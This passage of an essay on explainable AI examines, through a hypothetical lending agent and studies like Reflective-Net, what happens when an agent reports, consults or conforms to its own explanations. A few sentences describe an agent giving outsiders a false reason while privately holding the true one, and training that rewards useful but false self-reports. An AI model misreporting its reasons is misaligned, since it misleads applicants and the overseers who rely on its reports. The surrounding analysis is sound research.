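If the agent conforms, it refuses Ben no matter how low his debts are. It could conform by adding the rule "refuse anyone with a low income" to its debt check, or by replacing the debt check with "approve people with high incomes and refuse everyone else". The table shows what would happen to 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Explanation only reported | Income rule added to debt check | Income rule replaces debt check |
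|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 400 | approve | approve | approve |
| High income, high debt | 100 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Low income, low debt (like Ben) | 100 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Low income, high debt (like Anna) | 400 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

### Wrong factors

A wrong explanation can do harm even if the agent only reports it. Anna may spend a year raising her income, reapply with the same debts and be refused again. But the explanation doesn't change the agent's decisions unless the agent uses it. If the agent adds the income rule to its debt check, it refuses 100 people like Ben who would have got loans. If it replaces the debt check with the income rule, it still refuses those 100 people, and 100 people with high debts get loans it would have refused.

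Conforming to the explanation also makes it more accurate. "Approve if income is high" matches the agent's original decisions for 800 of the 1,000 applicants. It matches 900 after the agent adds the income rule and all 1,000 after the rule replaces the debt check. The agent now refuses Ben because of his income, since it would approve him if his income were higher. The regulative reasons that Peters describes can become true of a person's later decisions in the same way.

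The agent's later behaviour can't make the explanation Anna received correct, because the debt check produced her refusal. Even for later applicants like Anna, the explanation is only partly right if the agent has kept the debt check. Their low income is now enough for a refusal, but raising it wouldn't get them a loan because they would still fail the debt check.

The damage a wrong explanation does also depends on how the agent learned to use explanations. In *Reflective-Net*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) built an image classifier that makes a first guess, explains that guess, and then classifies the image again using the explanation as an extra input. The explanation is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps 16 separate maps from inside the network instead of combining them into one. They could also give the classifier an explanation for a label other than its first guess. The table shows the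 change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Explanations used in training | Tested with explanation of first guess | Tested with explanation of correct label | Tested with explanation of random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label or a random one | +1.0 | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| First guess only | 0.0 | +17.1 | −82.7 |

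The classifier in the bottom row was almost 100 percentage points more accurate with an explanation of the correct label than with one of a random label, so it must nearly always have given whichever label was explained. When it received an explanation of its own first guess, it repeated the guess, so its accuracy did not improve. It probably learned to do this because its first guesses on the training images were almost always right, so it never had to choose a label other than the one explained.

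The classifier in the top row was trained on many misleading explanations and learned to check them against the image, so it lost little when the explanation was wrong. Its realistic gain was also small, at 1.0 point, because nobody can explain the correct label without already knowing it.

### Redundancy

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary. This assumes that the explanation's only use is to produce the same outputs. An agent that keeps both might use the explanation for something else. For example, Roy and colleagues argue that developers can train the main system to perform well and the self-model to be accurate and readable, so the self-model can help people predict and control the agent in ways the main system can't.

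Suppose the lending agent has to set aside money for next month's loans and uses its explanation to quickly estimate how many of the 1,000 applicants it will approve. The income rule correctly predicts 500 because its 100 mistakes in each direction cancel out. An explanation can therefore be useful for planning even if it is neither perfect nor faithful. But if a debt-relief scheme clears the debts of 200 people like Anna, the agent will approve 700 applicants while the income rule still predicts 500. The agent will then run out of money because its explanation was based on income instead of debt.

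An explanation might also be redundant because it tells the agent nothing new. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* points out that the most common kind of explanation is calculated from the input and the model's prediction. Such an explanation can only help someone make better use of the information they already have. Because of this kind of redundancy, Roy and colleagues had to remove their agent's memory to make it use its own messages.

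Reflective-Net gained a little accuracy from explanations calculated entirely from the image and the network. When Schneider and Vlachos replaced the explanations with random noise, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so the extra layers that process the explanation don't account for the gain. A network processes an image in a fixed number of steps, so it can benefit from being given a result it could in principle have computed itself.

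Explanations can also help an agent correct itself during training, as they did when Stammer and colleagues used a critic's feedback to reduce a network's reliance on misleading grey squares. In another version of their method, a model answers questions about photographs and explains its answers in words. A language model ranks several possible explanations, and the first model trains on the top-ranked one and the correct answer. Accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 85.1% for training on answers alone, but this was a single run. The language model also drew on what it had learned from other text, so some of the gain may have come from that knowledge rather than the explanations.

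Rudin's argument does apply if the agent conforms completely to its explanation. Once the income rule has replaced the debt check, the original model is no longer needed. The agent has become an inherently interpretable model, which is what Rudin recommends. But she would want the lender to choose a simple rule by testing it on repayment records, whereas this agent got its rule from a mistake about Anna.

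### Missing detail

Anna can't tell from "your income was too low" how much more she would need to earn. An agent that consults the explanation can make up for gaps like this, because it still has her full application and the model that assessed it. An agent that conforms to the explanation has to fill them itself, here by choosing a new minimum income. If Anna earns £20,000 and the agent sets the minimum at £30,000, it will refuse someone who earns £28,000, although nothing about Anna's case supports refusing them.

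A detail missing from an agent's explanations can also mislead the agent when it learns from them. This is probably why Stammer and colleagues' method failed with coloured digits. The learner's maps couldn't show a pixel's colour separately from its position.

The method worked with the grey squares, where a map of locations could distinguish the square from the digit. When the critic had separate images without that shortcut, self-explaining reached 88.4%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary training that included those images. Stammer and colleagues expect explanations based on concepts instead of pixels to solve the problem with colours, but they haven't tested this.

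### Two models to troubleshoot

If the agent only reports its explanations, an engineer can troubleshoot its decisions without considering the explanations. Rudin's objection that there are two models to troubleshoot then matters mainly to people who need the explanations to be right.

The problem gets worse when the agent consults its explanations. If it refuses Ben with a debt score of 0.6, the fault could be in the debt score, in the explanation of Anna's refusal, or in the weight the agent gave that explanation. An engineer can still find the fault if the agent stores these separately. When she removes the explanation and runs Ben's application again, the score is still 0.6 but the agent approves him, so the explanation caused the refusal. But if the agent had retrained its debt model to agree with its explanations, the engineer would have no separate rule to remove and would need a copy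 of the model's old parameters.

Having two models can also help. The debt check would approve Ben and the income rule would refuse him, so the agent could notice the conflict and ask a person to look at his case. Retraining the debt model to agree with the income rule would remove this warning.

### Conflict of interest

A bank may prefer an explanation that gives a refused applicant no grounds for a challenge. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) adds that the bank may also want to hide the actual reason because applicants who knew it might make the smallest change that would get them approved. Rudin describes a related conflict of responsibility, in which a company profits from a model without suffering from its mistakes. For example, a prisoner could spend extra years in prison because of a wrongly calculated risk score.

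Most of this conflict disappears when the agent uses the explanation privately. A false account of Anna's refusal would only lead the agent to make worse decisions, so a lender that wants good decisions also wants an accurate account. This holds only if training rewards accuracy, and Roy and colleagues warn that training may instead reward useful but false messages.

The conflict returns when the agent reports to outsiders. It could privately attribute Anna's being refused to her debt but tell her the reason was her income. Evidence that an agent's private explanations are accurate is therefore not evidence that it reports them accurately.

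If an agent has to act on the reasons it gives, giving a false one can be expensive. An agent that has to act on what it told Anna must refuse Ben and the 99 others like him. Suppose 90 of them would have repaid, earning the lender £1,000 each, and 10 would have defaulted, costing it £5,000 each. The false statement then costs the lender a net £40,000. But the lender could avoid this cost by giving a reason too vague to rule anything out, such as "your overall financial profile". A false reason would also cost the lender nothing if it was happy to follow that reason anyway.

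A rule that forces an agent to conform to the reasons it gives may not amount to a commitment like a person's. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that AI systems can be accountable if they are committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. On this account, a system with such a commitment must be able to maintain good performance by changing itself appropriately. An agent that automatically turned every reason it gave into a rule, including mistaken ones, would probably not meet this requirement.

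### The objections compared

| Objection | Explanation only reported | Explanation consulted | Decisions conform to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factors | Misleads people but changes none of the agent's decisions | Can change close decisions | Can change many decisions, and becomes true only of later ones |
| Redundancy | Applies if the explanation matches the model exactly | Mostly fails, because the explanation has other uses | Applies if the explanation settles every decision |
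| Missing detail | Applies | Weaker, because the agent still has the original model and data | Stronger, because the agent has to fill the gaps |
| Two models to troubleshoot | Applies to the explanation but not to the decisions | Stronger, though the two models can check each other | Strongest if retraining merges the two models |
| Conflict of interest | Applies | Weak in private use, but returns in reports to outsiders | Weaker if the stated reason is specific and costly to follow |

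### Whether using an explanation makes its errors worse

The best argument that the objections still apply is that an explanation isn't more accurate just because the agent is explaining itself. Studies conflict on whether language models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In Reflective-Net, explanations from a different network still produced a gain of 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 from the network's own. If self-explanations are wrong about as often as other explanations, an agent that acts on them will make some bad decisions as a result.

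An agent that uses its own explanations may also lose the evidence that would correct them. Most people like Ben would repay a loan, but if the agent refuses them all because of what it said about Anna, it will never see them repay, and its records will contain nothing to contradict the income rule.

By contrast, Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that false explanations of one's own actions can improve later reasoning. People often act first, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopt them. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one of two holiday destinations, and the participants came to like that destination more.

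Cushman thinks that explaining our actions by reasons we didn't have is useful on average, because instincts, habits and social norms contain information that reasoning lacks. Suppose an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, then concludes that it did so because it believed heights were dangerous. It had no such belief at the time, but heights are dangerous, and the infant can use the belief in situations that its instinct doesn't cover. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

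A trained classifier is like an instinct in that it has learned things from repayment records that nobody has put into words. But the infant still identifies the right factor, the height. If it had concluded that the carpet near the edge was dangerous, it would have learned something useless from the same instinct. The lending agent's explanation of Anna's refusal is more like this mistaken explanation about the carpet.

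Cushman also accepts that rationalization would do harm if people acted only from sound reasons or by mistake. Someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that they must be in the living room. Similarly, if the agent had refused Anna because of a data-entry error, a rule based on her refusal would spread that error to other people.

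A better reason to think the objections don't apply is that the agent can test its explanation, while Anna can't. It can run her application again with a high income, see that she still fails the debt check, and reject the explanation before it assesses Ben. *Training models to predict and explain their in the wild* describes training a language model to do part of this, by proposing causes for its own behaviour and changes to the prompt that would test them.

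An agent that always ran such tests could catch many wrong factors before they did damage, but having access to its own model doesn't guarantee that it will run them. It also needs to test an explanation before changing the model to match it. If the agent first replaces its debt check with the income rule and then runs Anna's application with a high income, it will approve her, and the mistaken explanation will pass the test.
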